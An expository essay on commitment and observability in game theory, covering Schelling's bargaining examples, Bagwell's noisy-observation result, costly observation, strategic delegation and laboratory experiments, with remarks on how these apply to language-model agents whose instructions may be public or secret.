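# Commitment and the Visibility of Rules in Interactions among AI Systems

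## What commitment is and why it matters who can see it

In game theory, a party makes a commitment when it binds itself to an action before the other parties choose, or to a rule that fixes what it will do in each circumstance it may meet. Giving up freedom of choice is often a loss, but it helps when it changes what somebody else does. For example, a seller may lower the price because the buyer has no power to pay more, or a rival may stay away because an attack would set off a response that nobody can stop. Both effects depend on what the other party knows, since a seller who has never heard of the buyer's limit has no reason to lower the price.

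An AI agent can itself carry out a commitment, even one with complicated conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that developers will have incentives to build systems that can make credible commitments, such as to erase any private information they receive. It also warns that the same ability could be used for extortion and brinkmanship.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

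A game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The participants are called players, and a player's payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for that player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended.

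A strategy is a full plan of play. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the idea to John von Neumann, who in 1928 defined strategies as plans of action for all observable contingencies. The contingencies must be observable because a plan can respond only to what the player will see. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Myerson justifies using it as a prediction by arguing that the players could not all believe any other prediction, because at least one of them would prefer to do something else. When a game has several equilibria, this argument does not determine which one the players will reach.

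The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more by defecting (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

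Talking before they play should not help the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, according to *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996). Cheap talk consists of messages that are costless, nonbinding and unverifiable. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a message about what the speaker will do: whether the speaker would want to do it if the listener believed it, and whether the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will meet you at the second restaurant" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together. "I will cooperate" fails both in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the speaker does better by defecting even if believed, and a speaker who intends to defect wants to be believed just as much. Farrell and Rabin add that real people lie less than this reasoning implies and often cooperate when they expect the other to, so cheap talk may change behaviour even where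 theory predicts no effect.

### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how limiting one's own choices can be an advantage. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) put it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, not from the book itself.

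His main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it, so the seller has little reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will pay no more than $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has settled the price entirely in his favor by making every higher price worse for himself.

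The bet is a commitment device, which is anything that makes a commitment binding, either by fixing the agent's actions directly or by attaching a penalty to breaking its word. The buyer is the leader, the player who commits first, and the seller is the follower, who responds. Schelling insists that the leader gains only if the follower sees the commitment and understands it; otherwise the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. He also points out that the bet binds the buyer only if the third party refuses to cancel it. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and the third party, who collects nothing if the sale fails, might well accept.

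If A visibly commits to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, B defects and collects 3, leaving A with 0. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) shows that no unconditional commitment by one side brings about mutual cooperation in this game, whereas a conditional one can. Suppose A commits to the rule "cooperate if B cooperates, otherwise defect", and has some means of making its move depend on B's. B now chooses between 2 and 1, and cooperates. Applying the rule requires information about B, just as B needs information about the rule. This becomes circular when both players want to condition on each other. Programs that read each other's source code can resolve the circularity, as can contracts that an outside party enforces.

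### Threats, promises and credibility

Some statements that sound like threats only report what the speaker would want to do anyway, such as a firm's warning that it will cut its price if a competitor does. Schelling is interested in threats to do something that the threatener would have no reason to do when the time came, because it would hurt both sides. The threatener wants to make such a threat but never to carry it out. A promise works the same way, except that it offers a benefit instead of harm. Once the other side has done its part, the promiser only loses by keeping the promise. Schelling points to the corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden but makes it possible for a lender to do business with the firm.

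Credibility is the degree to which other players expect an agent to carry out a threat or promise. Bindingness, by contrast, depends on the agent and its circumstances, so an agent can have either one without the other. A bluffer can be credible without being committed. If an agent is committed but nobody believes it, the commitment restricts its choices without influencing what the other players do.

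Players can also connect the two without contracts or courts. In an example from Myerson, two players first play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator gains 20. They then play a second game with two equilibria, one worth 50 to each player and the other worth 20 to each. They plan to play the good equilibrium if both cooperated in the first game and the bad one otherwise. A player who defects against a cooperator now gains 20 in the first game but loses 30 in the second. The punishment is credible because, once both players expect the bad equilibrium, neither gains by being the only one to deviate from it. But each player must learn what the other did in the first game, because that determines which equilibrium they play.

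### A worked case of deterrence

Deterrence means keeping another agent from an action by making it expect a response that would harm it. In the following game, agent A decides whether to take a resource that agent B uses. If A takes it, B either yields or retaliates, and retaliation harms both.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves the resource alone | 1 | 3 |
| A takes it and B yields | 2 | 1 |
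| A takes it and B retaliates | 0 | 0 |

We can solve such a game by starting from the last move and working backwards, a method that *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) calls backward induction. Once A has taken the resource, an unbound B gets 1 for yielding and 0 for retaliating, so it yields. A foresees this and takes the resource, because taking it gives A 2 and not taking it gives A 1. B can threaten beforehand to retaliate, but A ignores the threat because it has worked out that B will yield.

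Now suppose B has a disclosed rule, one that A can read, which binds B to retaliate whenever A takes the resource. A would get 0 by taking the resource and 1 by leaving it alone, so A leaves it alone. B then gets 3, two more than before, and avoids the loss from retaliating.

A hidden rule binds B just as firmly, but A cannot read it and can only assign a probability *p* that B has bound itself. If A takes, it expects *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 2, or 2(1 − *p*), compared with a certain 1 from leaving. So A takes whenever *p* is below 1/2. (The threshold depends on the temptation: if taking without a response gave A 4 instead of 2, *p* would have to reach 3/4 before A held back.) At *p* = 0.3, A expects 1.4 from taking, so it takes. If B has bound itself, both get 0, whereas an unbound B would have yielded and kept 1. At *p* = 0.6, A expects only 0.8 from taking, so it leaves, and B gets 3 even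 if it has no rule.

| B's payoff | A can see whether B is bound | Hidden, *p* = 0.3 | Hidden, *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B has bound itself** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **B is free** | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the two hidden columns, binding itself never benefits B. It lowers B's payoff by 1 if A takes and makes no difference if A leaves. If A works this out, it has little reason to suppose that B bound itself, which lowers *p*. The doubt therefore needs some other source if it is to protect anyone. Perhaps many agents of B's type carry such a rule because their owners installed it for other reasons. Between states, doubt of roughly this sort can be enough. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* explains the West's restraint over Hungary in 1956 by the belief that the Soviet Union was strong enough and "likely enough" to react militarily.

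*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) provides experimental evidence, from bargaining rather than deterrence, that people grasp the difference between a visible and an invisible commitment. Two players each demanded part of 100 points. They received what they demanded if the total was no more than 100, and otherwise both got nothing. A demanded first, and B could commit in advance to not looking at A's demand. Not looking can help B, because if A knows that B will look, A can demand a large share and expect B to settle for the rest, but if A knows that B won't look, A has to guess what B will demand, and the natural guess is an even split.

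B players made this commitment in 70.7% of cases when A could see it and in 18.2% when A could not. Refusing to look earned them more than looking when A could see their choice (an average of 46.3 points against 31.2) and less when A could not (21.4 against 33.7). The advantage of committing is apparently not obvious, even in a simple game with money at stake. Fewer than 40% of B players made the visible commitment at first, and this rose to more than 85% with practice, towards the end of the fifteen rounds.

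### Four things another agent might see

In the examples so far, A has either seen B's rule or not seen it. Outside these examples, observability (how much others can learn about an agent's rule or move before they choose) has several parts. A may know that a commitment exists, what its terms are, whether it really binds B, and what B finally did, and it can know any one of these without the others.

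The existence of a commitment can go unnoticed for simple reasons. In Schelling's example of bargaining by letter, each side may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, leaving them stuck with incompatible positions. The problem takes a new form with language-model agents, which are large language models that choose actions in an environment to pursue a goal or act for a user. Their operators can steer them with written instructions, and the agent on the other side might not see those instructions or know that they contain a fixed rule. Operators can very easily publish the instructions or keep them secret.

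Knowing that B has a rule is of limited use to A if the rule is vague. "B will retaliate if A takes too much" leaves both sides looking for a reading under which B need not retaliate, and Schelling argues that any loophole the other side can see weakens the threat. Myerson concludes that deterrence requires coordination with the adversary, who has to understand the rule in detail. Software has an advantage over a human negotiator here, because B can give A an exact copy of its code and A can run the copy on invented cases. The advantage shrinks when the behaviour comes from a trained neural network. Its weights, the numbers set by training, can be copied just as exactly, but a reader cannot in general tell from them what the system will do in an untested case. Zhu and colleagues also caution that asking agents to reveal their source code may be impractical.

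Reading a rule does not show whether it is binding. Schelling mentions trucks that carry a sign saying the driver does not control the alarm and lock. The sign is useful only if a thief believes it, and he cannot tell from the sign whether it is true. Copyable code has the same problem. B can replace a program as quickly as it can copy one, so A needs some assurance that the code it read is the code that will run, and that B's owner cannot intervene. The more complete that assurance is, the less anyone can do if the rule is triggered by mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists the loss of recourse in high-stakes situations among the dangers of commitment by AI systems.

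Reputations rest on conduct, which can also be invisible. A voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot cannot prove that he delivered it, so Schelling suggests that the buyer may have to pay according to who wins the election. He also describes a case from 1950, in which the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced larger aid allotments for countries with sound policies and smaller ones for the rest. The announcement was hard to believe because the agency had never fixed the base figures, so no one could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. AI systems can do better because software can log every action as it happens, but a log that its owner can edit or withhold proves little to anyone else. Logs also reveal little about threats, because a threat that works is never carried out. A record of unbroken peace looks the same whether B had bound itself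 to retaliate or would have yielded the first time A tried.

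## A first mover whose choice is seen imperfectly

Followers often see a commitment only imperfectly. The reports they get may be wrong, checking what the leader did may take time or resources, or they may have seen too little, like an attacker who has watched a guard's rounds for only two nights. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in the observation of the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Later researchers have mostly accepted the proof but disputed how far it applies.

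### Why a little noise can remove the whole advantage

In the following game the leader chooses action A or B and the follower chooses a or b. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays a | Follower plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays B** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays B, which gives it 1 more than A whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply to B is b, so each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its choice, the follower answers A with a and B with b. The leader therefore plays A, which gives it 5 rather than 4. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when the leader commits to its best strategy and the follower sees it and responds optimally. Commitment raises the leader's payoff by 1 and lowers the follower's by 2.

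Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's action, and the signal is wrong 5% of the time. The leader can then no longer play A for certain in equilibrium. Players' expectations are correct in equilibrium, so the follower would be sure of A, treat any signal of B as an error, and play a regardless. But then the leader could switch to B and get 6 instead of 5. Playing B for certain is an equilibrium, because a follower who is sure of B plays b after either signal, and the leader then gets 4 from B but would get only 3 from A.

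This argument does not depend on the size of the error, so it holds even for a signal that is wrong once in a million times. If the signal were perfect, a follower who expected A and saw B would know that the leader had played B. With any noise, the follower can attribute the unexpected signal to error, so the leader's move no longer influences the follower's choice, even though it is still irreversible.

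### A leader who is slightly unpredictable

Bagwell's conclusion concerns pure strategies, in which a player does not randomise. In a mixed strategy, the player picks each action with a fixed probability. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, whose outcome approaches the Stackelberg outcome as the noise shrinks.

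To find the mixed equilibrium with 5% noise, let the leader play A with probability *p*, and let the follower always play a after signal A and play a with probability *q* after signal B. A player is willing to randomise only if both actions have the same expected payoff, so we get one equation for each player.

Suppose that after signal B the follower thinks the leader played A with probability *m*. Its expected payoff is 2*m* + 3(1 − *m*) from playing a and *m* + 4(1 − *m*) from playing b. These are equal when *m* = 1/2, so the follower is indifferent only if a B signal is wrong as often as it is right. Wrong B signals occur with probability 0.05*p* and correct ones with probability 0.95(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* = 0.95.

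The leader gets 3 from A and 4 from B, plus 2 if the follower plays a. The leader is therefore indifferent between A and B when playing A raises the chance of a by exactly 1/2. The chance of a is 0.95 + 0.05*q* if the leader plays A and 0.05 + 0.95*q* if it plays B. The difference is 0.9(1 − *q*), which equals 1/2 when *q* is about 0.44. The follower then answers A with a about 97.2% of the time, and the leader gets 3 + 2 × 0.972, or about 4.94.

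So the leader keeps nearly all of its advantage by playing B now and then. If it never played B, the follower would have no reason to act on a B signal. For an error rate *e*, the same steps give *p* = 1 − *e* and *q* = (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*).

| Signal wrong | Leader plays A | Follower plays a after signal B | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.99 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.44 | 4.94 |
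| 10% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 4.88 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0 | 4.50 |

Beyond 25% noise, the formula for *q* turns negative and this equilibrium disappears, so the leader's payoff drops from 4.50 to 4. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found the same limit by computer for this game. At 1% noise he found three equilibria: the pure one, the one near Stackelberg, and another mixed one in which the leader rarely plays A.

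Results differ on which of the three equilibria to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome. But *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) mentions a study by Oechssler and Schlag in which almost all the evolutionary and learning processes considered led to the pure equilibrium, where commitment is worthless. For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that small noise can destroy particular pure equilibria, although in nearly all games at least one of the noiseless outcomes approximately survives.

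### When looking costs something

A follower may also be able to see the leader's action perfectly, but only by paying a fee. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it won't pay to look, however small the fee. The leader then has no reason to play A, and commitment again has no value.

In a game with only a few possible actions, randomising also solves this problem. Suppose looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.05 in the game above. The leader plays A with probability 0.95, and the follower looks half the time and plays a unless it sees B. Looking changes the follower's action only when the leader has played B, which happens 5% of the time. The follower then gains 1, so its average gain from looking is 0.05, exactly offsetting the reduction. The leader gets 5 from A. From B it gets 4 if the follower looks and 6 if not, which also averages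 5, so it keeps the full Stackelberg payoff.

This does not work in every game. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests in which rivals choose how much to spend to win a prize, such as two lobbying groups that want different laws. Suppose the prize is worth 120 to the leader and 80 to the follower, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If they spend at the same time, the leader spends 28.8, the follower spends 19.2, and the leader's expected profit is 43.2. If the leader goes first and the follower sees how much it spent, the leader spends 45, the follower cuts back to 15, and the leader's expected profit rises to 45.

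Suppose the follower can pay a tiny fee to see what the leader spent. If the follower expects the leader to spend 45, it saves the fee and spends 15 without looking. But if the follower will spend 15 regardless, the leader does best by spending only about 27. The only amounts that are best replies to each other are 28.8 for the leader and 19.2 for the follower, so both spend what they would have spent if neither had moved first.

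Randomising cannot help the leader here because, whatever the probability that the follower looks, the leader's profit has a single peak as its spending rises. The leader therefore always has one best amount to spend, with no equally good alternative to randomise over, and the follower can calculate that amount without looking. Morgan and Várdy point out the irony that commitment loses its value because the leader's problem is mathematically well behaved. They extended the result to standard models of competing firms in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013).

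The value of commitment also depends on what the follower would see if it paid to look. Morgan and Várdy contrast contests with tournaments, in which the follower can observe a result that combines effort and luck. A long jumper may know exactly how hard a rival will try and still want to know how far the rival jumped. The follower therefore looks if the fee is small enough, and commitment keeps its full value.

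### What restores the value of commitment

All these failures require the follower to be certain of what the leader will do. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) drops this assumption by giving the leader private information, such as a firm's knowledge of its own costs. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Maggi shows that when the noise is small, every equilibrium is then close to the Stackelberg outcome, except possibly where leaders with different information choose the same action.

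A small change to our game shows how this can happen. Suppose 6% of leaders always play A and 6% always play B, for reasons of their own, and the follower cannot tell them from the rest. Whatever the ordinary leaders do, the follower must put the chance of A between 6% and 94%. It would disregard a signal that is right 95% of the time only if it were already more than 95% sure of one action, so it always acts on the signal. An ordinary leader now gets 4.9 from A and 4.1 from B, so it always plays A. This is the only equilibrium, which means that a little doubt about the leader's motives has undone the effect of the noise.

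Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer generalise the point. They define the value of information as the difference in payoff between a follower who gets the signal and one who does not, when the leader does not know which of them it faces. The last condition matters because the leader's knowledge can itself change the follower's payoff. In our game, a follower gets 2 instead of 4 because the leader knows it is watching. By this definition, information about the leader's action has no value in any pure equilibrium if the follower knows the leader's preferences. It can have value if the leader randomises or has private information. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that when a follower is free to ignore a signal or not to look, commitment has value only if information does. They expect information to have value in most real situations, where people are rarely certain of one another's rationality, preferences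 or beliefs.

This is slightly too strong as a strict condition. In the mixed equilibrium with 5% noise, the follower gets 2.05 on average, the same as if it ignored the signal and always played a, yet the leader gets 4.94. If the follower gives up no payoff to see the signal, it is apparently enough that it loses nothing by using it. If it must give up some payoff to look, it needs a real gain from the signal, though even a very small gain can support a large advantage for the leader. In the example with 6% stubborn leaders of each kind, the signal is worth only 0.01 to the follower, but it raises the ordinary leader's payoff from 4 to 4.9.

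Commitment also survives when the follower sometimes sees nothing but is never misled. Suppose the follower sees the leader's action perfectly with probability *s* and otherwise sees nothing. If it expects A, it plays a when it sees nothing and b when it sees B. Switching from A to B would then give the leader 4*s* + 6(1 − *s*), which is less than the 5 it gets from A whenever *s* is above 1/2. So a 60% chance of a perfect view supports A as a pure strategy. A signal that is right 99% of the time does not, because a follower expecting A would dismiss any indication of B as an error. *Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002) reports experiments of this kind with pairs of competing firms. Leaders gained more from moving first when followers were more likely to see their choice, although they did not exploit the advantage fully.

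### What people did in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The payoffs, in German marks, differed from those above but led to the same equilibrium probabilities. The signal was right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Each group had 40 students, half of them leaders, who played five rounds in fixed roles and never met the same opponent twice. Because play in the 90% group was still changing when the session ended, Huck and Müller repeated that condition with 22 new students and ten rounds. The version published in 2000 covers four levels of signal accuracy and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

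To produce the noise, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read the outside, decided, and only then opened the envelope.

| Signal right | Leaders playing A, first round | Leaders playing A, last round | Leaders playing A, all rounds |
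|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

Bagwell's equilibrium predicts that leaders end up playing B. At 90%, most leaders played B in the first round but moved away from it with experience. It seems odd that no such shift occurred at 100%. Huck and Müller suspect that students who had understood the game within two rounds grew bored and tried something else, though they also consider a concern for fairness as an explanation.

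The followers' behaviour explains most of the pattern. According to Bagwell's equilibrium, followers in the noisy sessions should have ignored the signal and always played b. After an A signal, they played b in only 16 of 212 cases. They treated the signal as if it were the action, and leaders learned to rely on this. When the signal is 90% accurate and the follower always believes it, a leader earns an average of 4.48 marks from A and 3.52 from B.

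With these payoffs, it makes sense for a follower to ignore a B signal only if more than 90% of leaders play A (or more than 99% in the more accurate version). The actual shares over the rounds of each session were well below these thresholds. Enough leaders behaved unpredictably to make the signal worth using, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer would expect. Müller's follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters*, attributed the results to the accuracy of the signal and ruled out the rival explanation that knowing who moves first is enough to produce them.

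The evidence for the mixed equilibrium is weaker. The leaders' choices in the last round are statistically compatible with it, but so few followers received B signals that the experiment could hardly test whether followers randomised as predicted. The cost of looking seems to have a more gradual effect in the laboratory than in theory. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, an earlier experiment by Morgan and Várdy found that leaders kept their advantage when the cost was low and lost it when the cost was high.

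### Agents that must spend computation to inspect one another

Software agents can read each other's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* that earlier work on commitment among computer agents assumed they were mutually transparent. In practice, reading and testing another agent's code takes computation, which is a cost of looking. The economic models above are about firms, lobbyists and students, so any conclusions about AI agents are inferences from them.

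An agent can weaken its own commitment by being too predictable. If everyone expects a widely used agent to follow a certain rule, nobody spends computation on checking it, and its operator can profit by quietly substituting a different rule. Others will foresee this and stop relying on the rule. Reducing the computation needed to check would not solve the problem if the agents choose from a continuous range, such as prices or bids, since in Morgan and Várdy's contests any positive cost of observation is enough to cause it. Variety might help more, because agents from different developers, running under different private instructions, have more to learn from checking each other than copies of one well-known model do.

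In the game above, the leader gains 1 when its choice is seen and the follower loses 2, so the follower will not volunteer to look. The leader may have to make its choice visible itself, for instance by supplying a proof of its rule that the follower's software checks automatically. As the 60% example suggests, occasional full inspections may also work better than constant but slightly unreliable reports, provided that the inspections happen whether or not the inspector expects to find anything.

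It is unclear how far the laboratory results carry over to AI systems. In the experiments with students, leaders kept their advantage because followers acted on what they saw. An agent that calculates an equilibrium and trusts it completely would behave more like Bagwell's follower. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that commitment regains its value if players are only boundedly rational, for example if they choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. Less perfect reasoners may therefore be easier to influence by commitment, and a leader might lose some influence as the agents it deals with become better at predicting it.

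## Delegates with visible or secret instructions

People often send someone else to bargain or compete for them, and the instructions they give don't have to match what they want. A client who would settle for $50,000 may tell a lawyer to accept nothing under $80,000. If the lawyer cannot depart from that instruction and the other side knows it, the client has made a commitment. Economists call this strategic delegation. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the idea to Schelling and gives salespeople, lawyers and sports agents as everyday examples.

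A language-model agent is a delegate too, and the other party usually cannot read its instructions. Economists have argued since the 1980s about a similar question, whether a firm's instructions to its manager can influence a rival who never sees them.

### Two sellers and their agents

Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) developed closely related models in which a firm's owner gains an advantage over a rival by rewarding the firm's manager for something other than profit. *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) tested a version in which the manager gets a bonus for every unit sold. The bonus has the same effect on output as telling the manager that a unit costs less than it does.

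Suppose two sellers offer the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make, so the profit per unit is 60 minus total output. Each seller's owner has an agent who decides how much to produce, and the two agents decide at the same time. The profit-maximising output for each seller is half the difference between 60 and the rival's output. When both agents maximise profit, each produces 20, the price is 60 and each owner earns 400.

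Now one owner visibly tells her agent to act as if a unit cost 25. Her agent subtracts the rival's output from 75 instead of 60 and produces half of the result. The rival's agent still uses 60, but it knows about the instruction. The outputs that are best replies to each other are now 30 for her agent and 15 for the rival's. The price falls to 55, so with a true cost of 40 the first owner earns 15 × 30 = 450 and the rival earns 225. These are the same outputs and profits as if the first owner had been a Stackelberg leader, although neither agent moved first.

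Whatever the rival produces, an agent given the wrong cost figure makes 7.5 units more than would be best for its owner, which in this market lowers her profit by 7.5², or 56.25. But the rival's cut in output from 20 units to 15 raises her profit by 106.25, so she gains 50 overall.

The rival's owner can do the same. If one owner understates the cost by *y*, the other does best to understate it by (60 − *y*)/4. This is 15 when *y* is 0, which gives the earlier figure of 25. When both owners understate the cost by 12, each is doing the best they can given the other's choice, and the agents act as if a unit cost 28. Each agent then produces 24, the price is 52, and each owner earns 288. The table lists the first owner's profit first.

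| | Rival's agent uses true cost | Rival's agent acts as if cost were 28 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own agent uses true cost** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Own agent acts as if cost were 28** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the owners. Each does better with the biased instruction whatever the other does, but when both use it they earn 224 less in total than they would with honest instructions. Customers gain because they get more of the product at a lower price.

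The owners do badly partly because their instructions are so simple. If both agents produced 15, each owner would earn 450. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites a 1991 paper by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai that proves a partial folk theorem for delegates. Under this theorem, a wide range of outcomes, including cooperative ones, can be equilibria even when the delegates play the game only once. The owners need contracts that specify more than a single cost figure, and each must be able to see the other's contract and rely on it not to change.

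The bias also reverses when sellers set prices instead of quantities. An owner then gains by telling her agent to act as if costs were higher, because the rival responds to a higher price by raising its own.

### When the rival cannot see the instructions

Suppose the first owner still tells her agent to act as if a unit cost 25, but the rival's agent cannot see this and keeps producing 20. Her agent produces 27.5, the price falls to 52.5 and she earns 343.75. Without the instruction she would earn 400, so it costs her 56.25 and gains her nothing, because the rival hasn't cut production. The rival can work out that she would do better without the instruction, so it has good reason to keep producing 20.

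Announcing the instruction does not solve the problem if the owner can change it afterwards. Once the rival has settled on 15 units, the first owner would like to privately tell her agent the true cost. The agent would then produce 22.5 units, and she would earn 506.25 instead of 450. A rival who expects this will ignore the announcement. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) analyses public contracts that the parties can always renegotiate in secret, when agents have private information about themselves. In its model, whether an announcement still has any commitment effect depends on how each agent's best action varies with the other's and on how directly the other side's actions affect the owner.

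*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) is the standard reference on contracts that rivals never see. Katz concluded that such contracts cannot work as commitments, as far as Nash equilibrium outcomes are concerned, when two things are common knowledge. The first is that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting it to work hard and deciding who bears the risk. The second is that the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz added that these conditions typically fail in practice. When they do, a contract written only to deal with the ordinary problems may commit the agent as a side effect.

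Later papers tend to repeat only the first half of this. In the working-paper version of their study, for example, Huck and colleagues report Katz as arguing that unobservable contracts have no commitment value at all. The example of the two sellers shows how the second half could matter. Suppose everyone knows that managers in this trade put in proper effort only if they get a sales bonus, and that the bonus makes them act as if a unit cost 25. The rival will then produce 15 without seeing any contract. The owner could still gain 56.25 by secretly removing the bonus, so the rival's belief is correct only if the extra effort is worth more than 56.25 to the owner. If it is, she gets the benefit of commitment from a contract she would have signed anyway.

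In 1997, Fershtman and Kalai responded to the general claim that unseen contracts cannot commit anyone. They showed conditions under which unobserved delegation can affect the outcome of an ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) write that the intuition behind the general claim may be convincing, but the formal analysis is not obvious.

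A secret instruction can still work in the ultimatum game, partly because the responder can gain from it without the delegate ever having to reject an offer. Suppose the sum is 100 points and the responder sends a delegate with a binding, secret instruction to reject anything below 40. If the proposer expects this, he offers 40 and the delegate accepts. The responder has lost nothing by giving the instruction, and so has no reason to replace it with a softer one. In the market, by contrast, the biased seller's instruction reduces her profit every time her agent produces.

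This seems compatible with Katz's result. An offer of 40 is already a Nash equilibrium outcome when the responder plays in person, but backward induction rules it out because a responder offered 10 would rather take it than get nothing. Using a delegate who must follow orders removes that decision, so the equilibrium survives. Delegation thus makes an existing Nash outcome more credible without creating a new one.

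This credibility is fragile, though. If there is even a small chance that the proposer will offer 10 by mistake, the responder can expect to earn more with a delegate who accepts every offer than with one instructed to reject 10. The proposer also has to guess the secret instruction. If he wrongly guesses that the delegate will accept 10, he will offer 10, the delegate will refuse, and both sides will get nothing.

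### What owners and delegates did in experiments

Fershtman and Gneezy tested delegation in the ultimatum game with real players. When proposers could not see the delegate's instructions, responders who used a delegate received a smaller share than those who played for themselves, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a low offer.

Proposers, however, got a larger share when they used delegates, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, since a proposer already moves first and his offer is final. According to Huck and colleagues, Fershtman and Gneezy found that responders may be less inclined to punish a greedy offer when rejecting it would also hurt the delegate. In their working paper, Huck and colleagues say the study's main insight is that a third player makes the game seem more competitive. Either way, adding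 a delegate can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the instructions, so comparing delegation with no delegation doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

Huck and colleagues tested visible instructions in a market with the same profits as in the two-seller example. Seventy-two students at Humboldt University in Berlin played as owners or managers, and each owner kept the same manager throughout. At the start of each of 15 "years", owners chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a sales bonus, which gave managers an incentive to act as if each unit cost 28. All four people in a market saw both contracts. The managers then chose an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28, either once or four times a year, and faced either the same rival firm throughout or a new one each year.

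According to the theory, every owner should choose the bonus, and if only one manager has it, that manager should produce 28 and the other should cut output to 16.

| | Theory | Same rival, four decisions a year | New rival each year, four decisions | New rival each year, one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owners choosing the bonus** | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| **Output with bonus, against a manager without** | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
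| **Output without bonus, against a manager with** | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |

Owners mostly avoided the bonus, and they were right to. Rival managers who saw the instruction produced just as much anyway, so making it visible didn't help the owner. At the average outputs in the last column, 26.3 and 20.6, an owner who chose the bonus earns about 345. When neither manager had the bonus in that version, total output averaged 42.2, which gives each owner about 376. Huck and colleagues calculated that, given how managers behaved, the profit-only contract was the better choice in all three versions whatever the other owner did.

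Huck and colleagues think that people's usual tendency to cooperate explains only part of the owners' behaviour. They cite an earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which about 22% of choices were cooperative when players kept changing partners, and such studies usually find that cooperation declines over time. In their own experiment, more than 66% of owners' choices were for the profit-only contract in every part of every version. In the version with a new rival each year and four decisions, all the owners chose it in the last five years. Managers without the bonus also seem to have disliked falling behind, and they were willing to lose money to punish an aggressive rival. Huck and colleagues wondered whether the theory would do better between firms with different costs, where some inequality is unavoidable.

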